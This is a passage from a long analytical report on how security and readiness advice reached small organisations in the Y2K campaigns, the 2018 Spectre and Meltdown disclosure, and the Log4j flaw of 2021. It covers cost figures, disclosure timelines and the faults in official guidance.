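Banks took on the role most readily. Fred Hochberg, the SBA's deputy administrator, said the bankers' association had put the agency's whole training programme into its own documents, and that NationsBank and Wells Fargo were distributing the material to customers. The Minneapolis Fed's *Nimble smalltown banks swatting Y2K bugs* describes a bank in Turtle Lake that copied a program for testing computers and gave it to local businesses. Unlike federal agencies, banks could also impose a penalty. Bennett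 said officers at one major bank expected to cut off 5% to 20% of its customers as bad risks for not doing enough repairs. Dennis had seen no such general rule, only letters asking borrowers what they were doing.

Banks also had a commercial interest in the warning. Wells Fargo paid for the NFIB surveys, and Comerica, a Californian bank, sold a special five-year loan for year 2000 equipment. According to ESJ, consultants charged about $150 an hour and mostly preferred larger clients. Dennis's example firm stood to lose $3,600 in a week, which would have bought 24 hours of consultancy. The research company Gartner predicted that 15% of US companies would have at least one critical failure. At that rate the firm's expected loss was $540, or less than four hours of consultancy. A firm of the same size that could not trade at all without its computers stood to lose about $15,000 in a week, so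 its expected loss was $2,250, or 15 hours of consultancy. Hiring an expert could therefore be reasonable for the second firm and wasteful for the first.

Large customers gave some suppliers another reason to prepare. Sears had 5,000 suppliers on its electronic ordering network and classed only 18% of them as critical to its business. The Senate committee warned that a supplier that failed a customer's review might lose the account for good, even if its own computers would have worked. But Dennis said most questionnaires that large companies sent to their small suppliers came back inaccurate or not at all.

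### Action 2000 and the firms it called laggards

Britain relied on Action 2000, which later ran the ratings of essential services, to persuade small firms to prepare. Ministers set it up in September 1997 as a private company so that owners would see it as independent of both government and the computer industry. Its chairman, Don Cruickshank, was the telecommunications regulator. Unlike the many firms selling solutions, it charged nothing. The UK Government's *Modernising Government in Action* (2000), a review of the whole programme, reports that small firms trusted the company for these reasons, though the government was assessing its own campaign.

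Action 2000 aimed mainly at the 250,000 companies with 10 to 249 staff, which produced around 30% of national output. It advertised nationally, ran a telephone line called Actionline and published guides on topics such as contingency plans and suppliers. In September 1999 it mailed a guide called *Last Chance* to more than 1.3 million businesses. It also persuaded banks and utilities to include its leaflets with their statements and bills and to pay the postage.

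Two of its schemes tried to get larger companies to help smaller ones. Pledge 2000, launched in July 1998, asked organisations to promise co-operation rather than litigation. It relied on goodwill, whereas the US disclosure act, which followed three months later, gave legal protection. More than 6,500 organisations signed, and smaller companies in particular found it a useful way to start talking to suppliers without fear of legal penalties. Even if all the signatories had come from the target group, they would have made up less than 3% of it. The National Mentoring Scheme held more than 500 free workshops where businesses shared what they had learned, but it began in April 1999, too late for firms that still had long repairs to make.

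According to the review, reaching agreement with trade associations and professional bodies at national level was slow, and Action 2000 could not get the full benefit in the time available. Some channels worked much better locally, so it hired its own regional managers. In Devon and Cornwall, where hotels and caterers were behind, a manager built links with local associations and councils and ran a local version of the mentoring scheme. The review reports that readiness there rose, but gives no number. This qualifies American senators' praise for trade associations. An association that already has technical staff and worried members can move quickly, as the securities industry's did, but a campaign that starts with two years left may spend much of that time negotiating with head offices.

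Small firms could also send staff on year 2000 courses under "Bug Busters", a training scheme with a £26 million budget that the prime minister launched in March 1998. Firms at first had to pay a nominal fee, and few took up the places. The government then made the courses free, and Action 2000 passed on the names of people who had called its telephone line. The scheme eventually trained over 44,000 people, at about £590 each if it spent the whole budget. The fee was probably not the only obstacle, since a ten-person firm that sends someone on a course also loses that person's work.

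Cruickshank accused firms with between 10 and 250 employees of playing a "high-risk game" with their profits and their employees' futures. Accountancy Age's *SMEs angry at Action 2000 'laggard' criticism* reported the response. The Federation of Small Businesses said it had been urging its members to prepare, and complained that the government had trained too few Bug Busters. A manufacturer's finance director pointed out that big companies wrote their own software, which was harder to untangle. Robin Guenier of Taskforce 2000, an earlier industry campaign, said most small businesses had one to three people and could upgrade their accounting software for about £300.

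Guenier's point was sound for those firms, but Cruickshank was criticising others. A company with 80 staff might well have custom software and machinery that a £300 upgrade would not fix. The Senate committee, looking at American firms, thought medium-sized businesses might be the most exposed, because they depended too heavily on technology to return to paper and might lack the resources to repair it.

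### How Action 2000 arrived at 86%

According to the review, 86% of small and medium-sized firms "achieved Year 2000 readiness". Its appendix shows that this was the share rated "on course/complete" in October 1999, in one of the *State of the Nation* surveys that Action 2000 had run since March 1998. The figure therefore includes firms that had not finished but were expected to do so in the remaining two or three months. The equivalent figure for businesses with more than 250 employees was 93%.

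Unlike the ratings for essential services, the small-firm figure came from a survey, so it depended on what firms knew about their own equipment and were willing to admit. The campaign's effect is also hard to separate from what firms would have done anyway. In March 1998, two months after its launch, just over a quarter of businesses had taken no action, so most had already started. Tech Monitor, a technology news site, reported that an August edition of the survey still found over a quarter of small businesses taking no precautions. An Action 2000 official told the site, in effect, that guidance could not make firms act.

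### January 2000

In September and October 1999, a survey of more than 400 executives at American firms with sales of $1 million to $5 million found that most considered themselves ready and 55% were not at all concerned, according to CNNMoney's *Small biz not bugged by Y2K* (1999). But John Koskinen, who chaired the President's Council, said in The Christian Science Monitor's *The challenge of Y2K* that he was still very concerned about small businesses operating "on a fix-on-failure basis", meaning that they would wait for something to break and then repair it.

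Cannabis Business Times' *Small Businesses Ignoring Y2K* cites an SBA report that 1.5 million small businesses had chosen to wait until 1 January to deal with the year 2000 problem. Most of them had no serious trouble. Neither the SBA nor the NFIB had any panicked calls on 3 January, the first working day, Hoover (2000) reported a week later in *Most small businesses win their Y2K gamble*. The Commerce Department's help centre for small business took about 40 calls, the same as on the days before. Callers described corrupted data in spreadsheets, and the SBA heard of occasional credit card reader failures, but nobody was unable to ship goods or pay staff.

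Calls are a weak measure of failures, because an owner with a broken till is more likely to ring the supplier than a federal agency. But the gap between forecast and outcome is too wide to be explained by firms not calling. If Gartner's 15% had applied to the 1.5 million firms, 225,000 would have had a critical failure. Even if all 40 calls had come from firms in serious difficulty, and only one such firm in a thousand had called, 40,000 firms would have been in serious difficulty.

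The forecasts for embedded chips were less accurate. In late 1998 and early 1999, experts projected that 2% to 3% would fail. Analysis of tests in the last quarter of 1999 put the rate at 0.001%, the Senate committee wrote in its final report. That is one failure in 100,000 chips, rather than 2,000 to 3,000. The better estimate came too late to help the firms that had spent 1999 checking equipment for these rare faults.

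Larger organisations had failures, including delayed Medicare payments, double billing by some credit card companies and an outage at the Hong Kong Futures Exchange. The committee thought the full extent of the problems would probably never be known, because companies and countries had no reason to report those they could fix quietly. The website of the international body that collected reports listed no incidents for 32 countries, including Britain, Australia and Germany, although reliable news services had reported many there.

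### Whether the spending was wasted

Estimates of the cost differ widely because nobody had agreed on what to count. The US Commerce Department put spending by American government and business at about $100 billion, and Gartner put it at $150 billion to $225 billion. The research firm IDC estimated $134 billion for the US and $320 billion worldwide, while a Newsweek journalist put the world total at $500 billion. After the date had passed, IDC said that hype had cost $70 billion worldwide, as Barton reported in the New Zealand Herald. That is 22% of IDC's world total, which implies that most of the money had been needed.

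Some of the spending only brought forward purchases that firms would have made later. Tillamook, an Oregon dairy cooperative with about 400 staff, heard of the problem from its auditors in February 1996. Its chief executive told the senators that it would spend more than $1 million and was fitting about five years of upgrades into one. Its computing department had only two people, and better-paying companies in Portland had hired most of the region's qualified programmers.

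Evidence that many small organisations could have done less came from Cambridge University before the date arrived. It has more than 150 departments, institutes and colleges, which Anderson treated as a broad sample of small and medium-sized businesses, since between them they run laboratories, feed and house students, treat patients and fly aircraft for aerial photography. From mid-1998 each one listed its systems, identified the critical ones, and tested them or asked the supplier. Most systems were fine, and the faulty ones fell into five groups:

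- systems that needed only a new date set by hand in January, mostly personal computers;
- systems whose faults did not matter to their users, such as a heart monitor that would print the wrong date on a tape that staff interpreted at once;
- equipment that researchers had built themselves, where a late repair would inconvenience only them;
- systems that would have failed but for a software update from the supplier, including all the major capital equipment affected;
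- systems that would fail and had no update, which the university replaced, including some radiation counters, two door-entry systems and three burglar alarms.

Anderson found no system in the last group whose failure would have been catastrophic. If an electronic door lock failed, someone could fit a metal one in half an hour. If the accounts failed, his laboratory could write its 200 to 300 cheques a month by hand. He concluded that the average small business owner who had done nothing "appears to be acting quite rationally".

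The argument was published on 11 December 1999, before events could test it, and what happened in January supported it. The sample is a weak guide to small firms because a university department does not lose its customers if its systems are down for a week, and it has colleagues who understand computers. The fourth group also shows that owners who did nothing were relying on other people's work, since manufacturers had repaired the expensive machines. Anderson attributed those repairs to the manufacturers' fear of lawsuits.

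In *The Y2K scare*, the economist John Quiggin (2004) compared English-speaking countries, which had spent heavily on the problem, with countries that had not. Italy's official Y2K body first met in February 1999, and repairs there covered only critical systems. Eastern European countries did almost nothing. Neither Italy nor Eastern Europe had significant failures, although a British business group had advised travellers to avoid Italy and Germany for five weeks around the new year. Quiggin concluded that most of the money spent specifically on Y2K was wasted, and that fixing systems as they failed would have been enough for all but a few critical ones.

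Quiggin also argued that the evidence was available in time. Gartner expected 35% of failures to occur during 1999, as accounting systems began to handle dates in 2000, and the rest from 1 January onwards. That implied about twice as many failures still to come. But 1999 passed without reports of any critical system failing, which suggested that none would fail in 2000 either. The weakness in this argument is that faults could go unreported. The President's Council, in a passage that Quiggin quotes, cited surveys before the date change in which over 70% of companies had already had year 2000 faults, almost all of them unknown to the public. The Council argued that companies could fix most faults without anyone noticing, which is also a good argument for fix-on-failure in a small firm.

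Defenders of the spending answered the comparison between countries partly by arguing that the low spenders used fewer computers. Basil Logan, who chaired New Zealand's readiness commission, called IDC's criticism flawed because it relied on countries such as Russia, Bulgaria and Vietnam. This argument is somewhat convincing for Vietnam but much less so for Italy. Quiggin added that countries with older equipment should have had more trouble, since the fault was worst in old systems.

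The Senate committee answered that late starters gained from the work of early ones. They could use diagnostic tools and published information that American companies had already paid for, and multinational companies repaired systems in the countries where they operated. Many countries and organisations had also set their computers' clocks back, which postponed the fault. *Reflection on Y2K*, Young's article for project managers, drew on surveys of people involved and likewise found that companies that started late usually met the deadline. Quiggin replied that if the fault required detailed checks of every device, one country's checks could not have protected another, and that if copying worked, Australia could have waited and copied too.

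Both sides are partly right, because only some software is shared between firms. A supplier that repairs a packaged accounting program repairs it for every customer in every country, so a small firm in Milan could benefit from work done in California. A bank has to repair its own programs, whatever other banks have done. Italy did repair some critical systems, so its experience supports doing the essential work and leaving the rest, which is close to what Quiggin recommended. Italy's experience does not show what would have happened if banks and telephone companies had done nothing. No country with many computers tried that, and no government carried out a serious study of costs and benefits afterwards.

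Looking back after 25 years, Quiggin accepted in *Y2K* that the work of programmers in large organisations with critical systems had been important and successful. He objected to the waste imposed on everyone else, including checks on microwave ovens. A software engineer who had worked on medical laboratory systems replied that his team had found faults that would have affected a company testing samples for millions of patients. The two accounts are compatible, since pathology laboratories and corner shops needed different advice.

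The evidence is strong enough to conclude that waiting was reasonable for a small firm that had recent packaged software and could work by hand for a few days. Waiting was riskier for a firm with custom software, because fix-on-failure works only if the owner can see the failure. The Senate committee had warned in February 1999 that a system that crashed was better than one that kept running and produced wrong results, since the errors could spread to other systems before anyone noticed. In the first NFIB survey, 38% of owners who used computers had only packaged software, while 39% said that at least half of theirs was custom. Asking owners what kind of software they had and whether they could manage on paper would have separated many of the firms that could wait from those that needed help.

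Advisers had little reason to tell firms which systems could wait. Quiggin pointed out that anyone who recommended waiting would take the blame if a system then failed, and would get little credit if nothing happened. Advisers who recommended checking everything could credit the checks if January passed without failures. The risk of lawsuits in English-speaking countries strengthened the incentive to recommend checking everything, and the firms that received the advice paid for the extra caution.

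## Spectre and Meltdown, 2018: advice after seven months of secrecy

Spectre and Meltdown, two flaws in the processors of nearly all modern computers, took most advisers by surprise, whereas those who gave advice on the year 2000 problem had known the deadline years ahead. A Google researcher told three chip designers about the flaws in June 2017, and the companies involved kept them secret for seven months. CERT/CC, which had coordinated such cases for 30 years, found out on 3 January 2018, the same day as the public. Its first note advised replacing the processor, which almost nobody could do.

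### How working ahead leaked data

Fetching a value from a computer's main memory typically takes more than 100 processor clock cycles. To avoid idling, the processor predicts which instructions come next, runs them early, and discards the results if the prediction was wrong. It also keeps recently fetched data in a small, fast store called the cache. Discarding the results did not clear the cache, which allowed data to leak.

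Suppose a program may read items 1 to 10 of a list, and an attacker gets it to ask for item 5,000, which is really part of someone's password. The processor has to compare 5,000 with the limit, but the limit is still being loaded from main memory, so the processor continues as if the request were allowed and reads one bit of the password. The attacker has arranged for the next instruction to load block A if the bit is 0 and block B if it is 1. When the limit arrives, the processor cancels the work without returning the bit, but block B stays in the cache. The attacker times a fetch of each block, finds that B arrives much faster, and knows that the bit was 1. Repeating the trick recovers the rest.

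This is a simplified form of the first of three variants described by Horn (2018), who works for Project Zero, Google's team for finding flaws in widely used products. In the first two, called Spectre, the attacker makes other software leak its own data. In the third, Meltdown, the attacker's program reads the operating system's memory directly, because the processor briefly works with forbidden data before refusing access. According to CERT/CC's note VU#584653, *CPU hardware vulnerable to side-channel attacks* (2018), Meltdown is easier to use because the same attack code works on most vulnerable machines, whereas a Spectre attack has to be tailored to the victim's software.

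On one Intel server chip, Horn read the operating system's protected memory at about 2,000 bytes a second. He also attacked from inside a virtual machine, which should be isolated from the computer hosting it, and after 10 to 30 minutes of preparation could read the host's memory at about 1,500 bytes a second. At that speed, reading a gigabyte takes almost eight days, but reading a 256-byte encryption key takes less than a fifth of a second once the attacker has found it.

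The fault was in the design of the chips, and a supplier cannot change circuits with a software patch. Meltdown affected Intel designs going back to 2010, according to *Meltdown and Spectre Critical Vulnerabilities* (2018), an advisory from CERT-EU, the response team for EU institutions. An article for companies, *What Are "meltdown" and "spectre" and Why Should a Business Care?*, warned that redesigning the chips would take years.

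In the meantime, suppliers could only change the software around the circuits. Operating systems could separate their own memory further from other programs, which dealt with Meltdown. Browser makers could make Spectre harder to exploit from a web page, and chip makers could alter the microcode, the low-level instructions inside a processor. Protection against the second Spectre variant needed both new microcode and new software, so Intel and Microsoft, for example, each had to supply part of it.

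### Who knew, and when

Horn reported the flaws to Intel, AMD and Arm on 1 June 2017, and several other researchers found them independently. Project Zero normally gives suppliers 90 days before it discloses a flaw, which would have ended on 30 August. It extended the deadline because the repairs were so complex, and agreed with the companies to disclose the flaws on 9 January 2018, according to SecurityWeek's *Tech Giants Hit by Meltdown, Spectre Respond to Lawmakers*.

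Some companies learned of the flaws months before others. Arm designs processors for other firms to make. Kim (2018) told senators in July 2018, in *Testimony of Joyce Kim*, that the company informed customers who develop their own versions of its designs within 10 days. Customers who manufacture Arm's finished designs heard only in January 2018, because they had no mitigations of their own to write. Microsoft learned months ahead under a nondisclosure agreement and began updating its cloud computers. The Wall Street Journal found that Intel gave advance notice to a small group of customers, including the Chinese companies Alibaba and Lenovo, according to CyberScoop's *Senators question vulnerability disclosure process after Spectre and Meltdown stumbles*. The Senate commerce committee confirmed that Huawei also knew in advance.

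Intel, AMD, Arm, Apple, Amazon, Google and Microsoft told Congress that they had not informed CERT/CC or US-CERT, the Department of Homeland Security's public warning team. The committee's chairman said IBM was the only company that reported contacting the US government before the disclosure, according to MeriTalk's *Lawmakers slam private sector for Meltdown and Spectre secrecy* (2018).

The companies disclosed the flaws on 3 January, six days before the embargo was due to end. Public signs had been appearing since November, and outsiders had noticed that operating system developers were preparing patches for what looked like a serious processor flaw.

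Intel said it had planned to tell the government, but the leak came first. It also said it had seen no need, since hackers had not exploited the flaws, according to ITPro's *Intel didn't warn US-CERT of Meltdown and Spectre until hacks were public*. These reasons are consistent only if Intel meant to give notice in the last few days before the planned disclosure, which would have left little time to prepare advice for thousands of organisations. Microsoft's programme for warning governments gives them five days' notice, so under the planned timetable it would have started on 4 January, a day after the public knew.

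### The advice to replace the processor

In the first version of its note, CERT/CC wrote, "Fully removing the vulnerability requires replacing vulnerable CPU hardware." It also advised installing patches but said they would only mitigate the problem. VentureBeat, a technology news site, wrote that if the companies came under pressure to supply new processors, the cost to them would be almost impossible to calculate.

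A day later CERT/CC removed the recommendation. An Intel spokeswoman told VentureBeat about the change, said it corrected "some inaccuracies", and added that Intel was working with CERT/CC to change the wording further. CERT/CC explained that its knowledge was developing quickly, that it was not currently recommending new hardware, and that it now advised installing operating system updates when available.

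CERT/CC's original advice to replace processors was more accurate than Intel suggested. Six months later, Art Manion, who managed CERT/CC's vulnerability analysis, told senators that fully resolving most of the flaws would require newly designed processors (*Written Testimony of Art Manion*, 2018). The advice fairly described the cause but was a poor instruction. VentureBeat suspected that no unaffected processors were available, in which case a firm that followed the advice would have paid for new processors with the same flaw.

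Canada's cyber incident response centre, CCIRC (2018), issued an alert on 4 January that listed CERT/CC's note as a reference. It recommended updates and added that organisations "may consider a replacement of CPU hardware" if mitigation failed, but did not explain how to tell that it had failed. The sentence about replacement is still on the Canadian government's website. CERT-EU published its advice on 8 January and did not mention replacement. It told readers to update operating systems and applications, and warned that this should deal with Meltdown but not with all of Spectre.

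The US government's alert contained a different mistake. On 4 January, US-CERT's *Meltdown and Spectre Side-Channel Vulnerability Guidance* (2018) directed readers to an Intel tool to detect the flaws, but the tool checked for another problem, described in Intel's security notice SA-00075. The notice on Meltdown and Spectre, listed further down the same alert, was SA-00088. US-CERT revised the alert ten times by 1 May, and the final version omits the link.

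In the current version of its note (revision 231, January 2022), CERT/CC calls replacing processors in working systems "not practical" and advises buyers of new machines to consider both the flaws and the slowdown from patches when choosing a processor. It also ranks systems by risk. Systems shared by several users or customers, including cloud systems, probably face the most. Machines used to browse arbitrary websites are also at risk, while single-user machines that give attackers no easy way to run code face "significantly lower risk". US-CERT's first alert linked to about 20 suppliers but contained no such ranking, which small organisations needed more than the links.

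### What happened to firms that patched promptly

WeLiveSecurity, a site run by the antivirus maker ESET, logged many of the problems with the updates. The main events of 2018 were:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 3 January | Microsoft announces Windows updates, but only for machines with compatible antivirus software |
| 9 January | Microsoft suspends its update for some older AMD processors |
| 11 January | Intel acknowledges that its microcode makes computers with older chips reboot more often |
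| 13 January | Dell, Lenovo and VMware suspend microcode updates for several kinds of Intel chip |
| 22 January | Intel asks everyone to stop installing the microcode |
| 29 January | Microsoft issues an emergency update that turns off its protection against the second Spectre variant |
| 20 February to 12 March | Intel releases replacement microcode, starting with newer chips |
| 27 April | US-CERT warns that Microsoft's January and February updates for Windows 7 created a new flaw |

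Intel's request on 22 January went to customers, computer makers and cloud providers. Navin Shenoy, an Intel executive, apologised for the "change in guidance" and said the patches had caused reboots and other unpredictable behaviour, according to Fortune's *Intel Says the Patch Designed to Fix Flawed Chips Is Faulty* (2018). Replacement microcode began to arrive on 20 February, 48 days after disclosure. Organisations that had not installed any microcode before then avoided the reboots, and nobody had reported an attack it would have stopped.

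The Windows 7 fault was more dangerous than the reboots. Meltdown let an attacker read protected memory, but the faulty update let any program both read and change it, and so take full control of the computer. CISA's *Meltdown and Spectre Side-Channel Vulnerability Guidance*, the final version of the US-CERT alert, records that a researcher had published working code to exploit the fault. Until they installed a later update, Windows 7 users who patched in January or February were more exposed than if they had waited.

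Some antivirus programs were incompatible with Microsoft's changes and could crash the computer. Microsoft therefore required antivirus makers to confirm compatibility by adding an entry to the Windows settings database. ESET made its products compatible on the first day. But a computer without the entry received no Windows security updates, even for unrelated flaws. A ten-person firm with an obsolete antivirus product could stop receiving these updates without knowing why. Microsoft did not lift the condition for Windows 7 and 8.1 until 10 April, more than three months later.

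Estimates of the slowdown varied widely. US-CERT's first alert put the loss at up to 30%, and tests by Phoronix, a Linux news site, found losses of 5% to 30% depending on the task. Intel said that typical home and business users should not see significant slowdowns. These statements are compatible because an office computer is idle most of the time, while a busy server is not. An operator whose servers lose 30% of their capacity needs about 43% more servers to do the same work, and one whose servers lose 5% needs about 5% more. US-CERT later dropped the 30% figure and told administrators to monitor their important systems. This advice was more accurate but of little use to anyone without an administrator.

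### What different organisations needed to do

An attacker could use the flaws only by running a program on the victim's machine. CircleID's *Meltdown and Spectre* (2018) explained that small offices were still at risk because most browsers run code supplied by the websites they visit. An attacker could therefore reach an office computer through a web page.

A small office therefore had to keep its browser and operating system on automatic updates and check that its antivirus product was current. Both steps were worth doing anyway and would have taken someone perhaps an hour. The office had no good reason to buy new computers or pay a consultant, and it could wait to update the microcode until a computer maker offered a stable version. Manion went further in his testimony, saying that individual users might not substantially improve their security by installing the updates and that everyone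 should consider carefully whether they needed them. But skipping Windows updates altogether would have left a firm open to other flaws that attackers did use.

Cloud providers had far more to do. Horn's attack on a host computer let a customer rent a virtual machine and read data belonging to the provider or to other customers. Providers had to update and restart their host computers and make up for the lost capacity. The largest had known about the flaws for months, and Manion credited major software and service providers with applying updates "that protected many users en masse". Partly because of the embargo, a small firm that kept its email and accounts with one of those providers got its most valuable protection without reading any guidance.

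Hospitals, factories and power companies were in a worse position. Manion advised against installing the updates on safety-critical systems without significant testing, which these organisations did not have time to do. In January 2018 the House Energy and Commerce Committee asked the companies why they had not included such sectors, according to Nextgov's *House panel probes Meltdown, Spectre embargo* (2018). Intel answered that the risk to most industrial control systems was probably low.

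There was still little evidence of real attacks. On 4 January, CCIRC reported no confirmed exploitation. In July, Kim said researchers had seen a rise in malicious code using the flaws only after the disclosure, and that Arm had been unable to extract data from a mobile system using Spectre on any of its processors. CERT/CC's note still rates the available attack code as a proof of concept, or demonstration, though CERT/CC may not have reviewed that rating recently. None of this rules out attacks, because the exploits leave no traces, as CCIRC warned. But criminals had easier methods, such as stolen passwords and phishing emails, and Manion thought the publicity had "arguably exceeded" the actual risk and drawn defenders away from more urgent work.

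### The dispute over the embargo

The companies defended the secrecy as standard practice. The more people who know of a flaw, the greater the chance that an attacker learns of it before there is a patch. The House committee's leaders accepted in their letters to the companies that early disclosure might help attackers. Manion told the senators that informing governments raised further difficulties. A government is both a customer and a regulator, so suppliers worry about treating it fairly alongside their other customers, and a company that tells one government has to decide which others to tell.

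At the Senate hearing on 11 July 2018, Bill Nelson, the committee's senior Democrat, called the failure to notify the government "just baffling and also inexcusable". John Thune, the Republican chairman, objected that Huawei had learned of the flaws before the US authorities did, and called the delays "a big mistake". Intel declined to attend. Maggie Hassan wanted to consider requiring the government's equipment suppliers to report flaws promptly, but Thune hoped to avoid legislation, according to Nextgov's *Senators vexed by slow pace of Spectre/Meltdown disclosures*.

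Manion took a position between the two sides. He called the process "reasonably successful", because competitors had cooperated and the main patches existed, but thought the companies had put too much weight on preventing leaks. CERT/CC usually notifies a wider group. In 30 years and tens of thousands of cases, he knew of only a few leaks by organisations it had told privately, and none by US-CERT or its sister teams. He also thought a flaw of this size was unlikely to stay secret for long, regardless of who was told.

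CERT/CC stood to gain from this argument, since it was asking companies to involve it, but its leak record is still the best evidence on the point. Concern about attackers justified keeping the flaws from the public, but it was a weak reason to exclude a coordinator with that record. A few weeks' notice would have given CERT/CC time to ask chip makers about replacement before publishing, and US-CERT time to check a link. Earlier notice would probably not have prevented the reboots, because the companies were already testing in secret and Intel's microcode still failed after months of development.

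Thune and Greg Walden, who chaired the House committee, wrote to CERT/CC on 17 July. Federal Times' *Tech vulnerability disclosure process is flawed, lawmakers warn* (2018) reported that they said it was unclear whether companies had enough time to test and install patches. They also objected that companies had described patches as "in place" or "implemented" when the patches were merely available. CERT/CC agreed about the wording in a reply that it later added to its guide on disclosure. But it rejected the idea of withholding disclosure until everyone affected could apply a patch, because nobody can privately notify every affected organisation. Some users never hear of a patch or cannot install it, so waiting for everyone would delay disclosure indefinitely.

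For a small organisation, the length of the embargo mattered less than whether the people it relied on had time to prepare. An IT provider that first heard of the flaws on 3 January had to work out what they meant while its clients were calling.

### Multi-party disclosure since 2018

On 21 May 2018 the companies disclosed two more variants, 3a and 4. Several of them had told the government more than a month earlier, Thune said. Arm had warned affected customers about a month ahead and sent its chief architect to brief the Department of Homeland Security. US-CERT published *Side-Channel Vulnerability Variants 3a and 4* (2018) the same day. That was only one day faster than in January, and the teams already understood this kind of flaw, so the case is modest evidence that earlier notice improves advice.

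Companies also changed their procedures. Arm set up a public web page for researchers' reports and adopted a disclosure policy based on two ISO standards, one for disclosing flaws and one for handling them. Plonk's *Furthering Intel's Security First Pledge with Cybersecurity Public Policy* describes Intel's work with a Washington policy centre on disclosure practice for hardware.

In *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure*, a set of slides for other response teams, Tyzenhaus (2018) wrote that CERT/CC's usual method, in which one coordinator corresponds separately with each supplier, "does not scale". She proposed a private online venue where suppliers could share files and discuss a flaw directly, and where latecomers could see the full history. Microsoft had told Congress that the companies needed a similar arrangement for Meltdown and Spectre, with conference calls and shared mailing lists.

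CERT/CC's guide now advises giving operators of critical systems, such as water, power and hospital equipment, advance notice when possible. Manion had proposed a similar order to the senators, in which chip makers would hear first, then suppliers whose products contain the chips, and then, in rare cases, major service providers, response teams and ISACs. Small organisations are necessarily absent from this list, but they can benefit if their sector's ISAC or their cloud provider is on it.

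Governments have since concentrated on the simpler case of one researcher and one supplier. In 2018 Manion had called disclosure in that case "largely a solved problem" and multi-party disclosure "unsolved". On 15 July 2026 agencies from the United States, Britain, the Netherlands and Japan published a joint guide for suppliers on running programmes to receive researchers' reports, according to *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter on disclosure. The same issue reported that the volume of flaws found with AI was overwhelming software maintainers. By then Anthropic had given only selected organisations access to a model that could find such flaws, which brought back the question of whom to tell first, on a larger scale.

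## Log4j, 2021 to 2022: advice for software that few could locate

The flaw in Log4j became public on 9 December 2021, and a patch was available within a day. Unlike the processors affected by Spectre and Meltdown, however, Log4j was hard to locate. Many organisations did not know whether they had it, and neither did many of their suppliers.

### How a log entry could run an attacker's code

Log4j is a component, written in the programming language Java, that other programs use to keep a log, which is a running record of events such as logins, searches and errors. Technicians read the log when something goes wrong. Developers rarely write their own logging code, because Log4j does the job well and is free. Volunteers maintain it under the Apache Software Foundation, a non-profit that supports free software projects.

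In July 2013 the volunteers accepted a contributor's proposal for a feature that made Log4j fetch data from other computers when a log entry contained certain text. Much of what a program logs comes from strangers, such as the name that someone types into a login form. An attacker who got the right text into the log could make the program fetch and run the attacker's own code, without a password and without any staff member clicking on anything. The US National Vulnerability Database gave the flaw, soon nicknamed Log4Shell, the maximum severity score of 10.0.

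The fullest account is the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the December 2021 Log4j Event* (2022), written by a panel of US officials and industry experts. It records that researchers had shown at a 2016 security conference how attackers could abuse the Java feature behind the flaw. The Board concluded that an experienced reviewer could have caught the flaw in 2013, but the volunteers who maintained Log4j lacked the resources for such a review.

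### One firm's search

Log4j is a file inside other software, so it does not appear in a computer's list of installed programs. By mid-December 2021, almost 7,000 free software projects depended on it, and companies had built many of those projects into products they sold. Apache does not track who uses its software, so it had no list of customers to warn.

Suppose a letting agency with nine staff has a security camera system that it bought through a local installer. The recording software runs on a small server in the back room, which accepts connections from the internet so that the manager can watch the cameras from home. The camera company wrote the recording software but bought its search function from another company, which built it around a free search engine that uses Log4j to keep its log.

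On Monday 13 December the manager reads about the flaw and checks the server, which lists only the recording software. A free scanning tool finds nothing, which is weak reassurance because the tool may not open the larger file that contains the search engine. The Dutch Institute for Vulnerability Disclosure (DIVD), a volunteer response team, warned in *Update Apache log4j2 remote code execution* (2021) that scans could not guarantee that an organisation had no vulnerable systems.

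The Dutch National Cyber Security Centre had published simpler advice two days earlier. Its *Install updates to address serious vulnerability in Apache Log4j* (2021) recommended that anyone unsure whether they used Log4j ask their software supplier. The manager therefore asks the installer, who asks the camera company, which asks the company that wrote the search function. If each of the three takes four working days to find out and reply, and nobody takes a day off for Christmas, the agency has its answer on 29 December.

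The agency does have one good option in the meantime, which is to disconnect the server from the internet. The manager can then no longer view the cameras from home, but they keep recording. Large organisations also took systems off their networks while they waited for patches. For a small firm, disconnecting was often the easiest sensible step because nobody had to find Log4j first.

### December 2021, day by day

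Most of the dates below come from the Review Board's report. The release dates of the second and third fixed versions come from *Security Notices*, which Bitnami, a supplier of packaged software, wrote for its users.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 24 November | An engineer at Alibaba Cloud, in China, emails Apache a description of the flaw and working demonstration code |
| 29 and 30 November | Apache's volunteers begin reviewing a repair on a public website |
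| 1 and 2 December | Cloudflare and Cisco detect the first uses of an exploit |
| 5 and 6 December | Apache adds the repair to its public code and labels a test version, without a security notice |
| 9 December | A Chinese security firm posts a partly hidden screenshot of an exploit; exploit code appears on GitHub, a site where programmers share files |
| 10 December | Apache releases version 2.15.0; CISA and its German counterpart publish alerts |
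| 11 December | NCSC-NL announces a public list of affected products |
| 13 December | Apache releases version 2.16.0; CISA opens an advice page and its own list |
| 17 December | CISA issues an emergency directive to federal agencies; Apache releases version 2.17.0 |
| 22 December | Agencies from the US, Britain, Australia, Canada and New Zealand publish a joint advisory |
| 23 December | Deadline for federal agencies to protect their systems |
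| 28 December | Deadline for the agencies' reports; Apache fixes another flaw in version 2.17.1 |
| 4 January 2022 | The US Federal Trade Commission warns companies to act |

The official announcement came 16 days after the first report, compared with seven months for Spectre and Meltdown. Apache decided against an embargo because so many organisations used Log4j that secrecy would have been impractical. Its volunteers also work in public, so anyone watching the project's website could have followed the repair for ten days before ordinary users heard of the flaw. The Board thought it reasonable to suppose that the Chinese firm, or someone connected with it, worked out the flaw by studying the test version. The firm did not answer the Board's questions, so this is unconfirmed. The Board advised projects to treat any visible repair as public disclosure and to publish a security notice at the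 same time.

It is less clear whether attackers had a head start. The Record's *Log4Shell attacks began two weeks ago, Cisco and Cloudflare say* (2021) reported the events of 1 and 2 December as attacks. A technology company told the Board that the activity it saw on those days looked like someone testing the Alibaba engineer's demonstration code. The Board also examined classified material and found no further evidence that anyone had used the exploit before 9 December. The Board's reading is better supported, and it makes the first alerts look timely, since they appeared within a day of disclosure.

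One technology company saw a surge of scanning less than two hours after publication. Five days after disclosure, Cloudflare was recording 400 attempts a second. Many of these came from researchers and security firms looking for vulnerable systems, so a firm that found attempts in its own records could not easily tell which were attacks. Akamai, another network company, attributed only about 57% of the first week's activity to known malicious sources.

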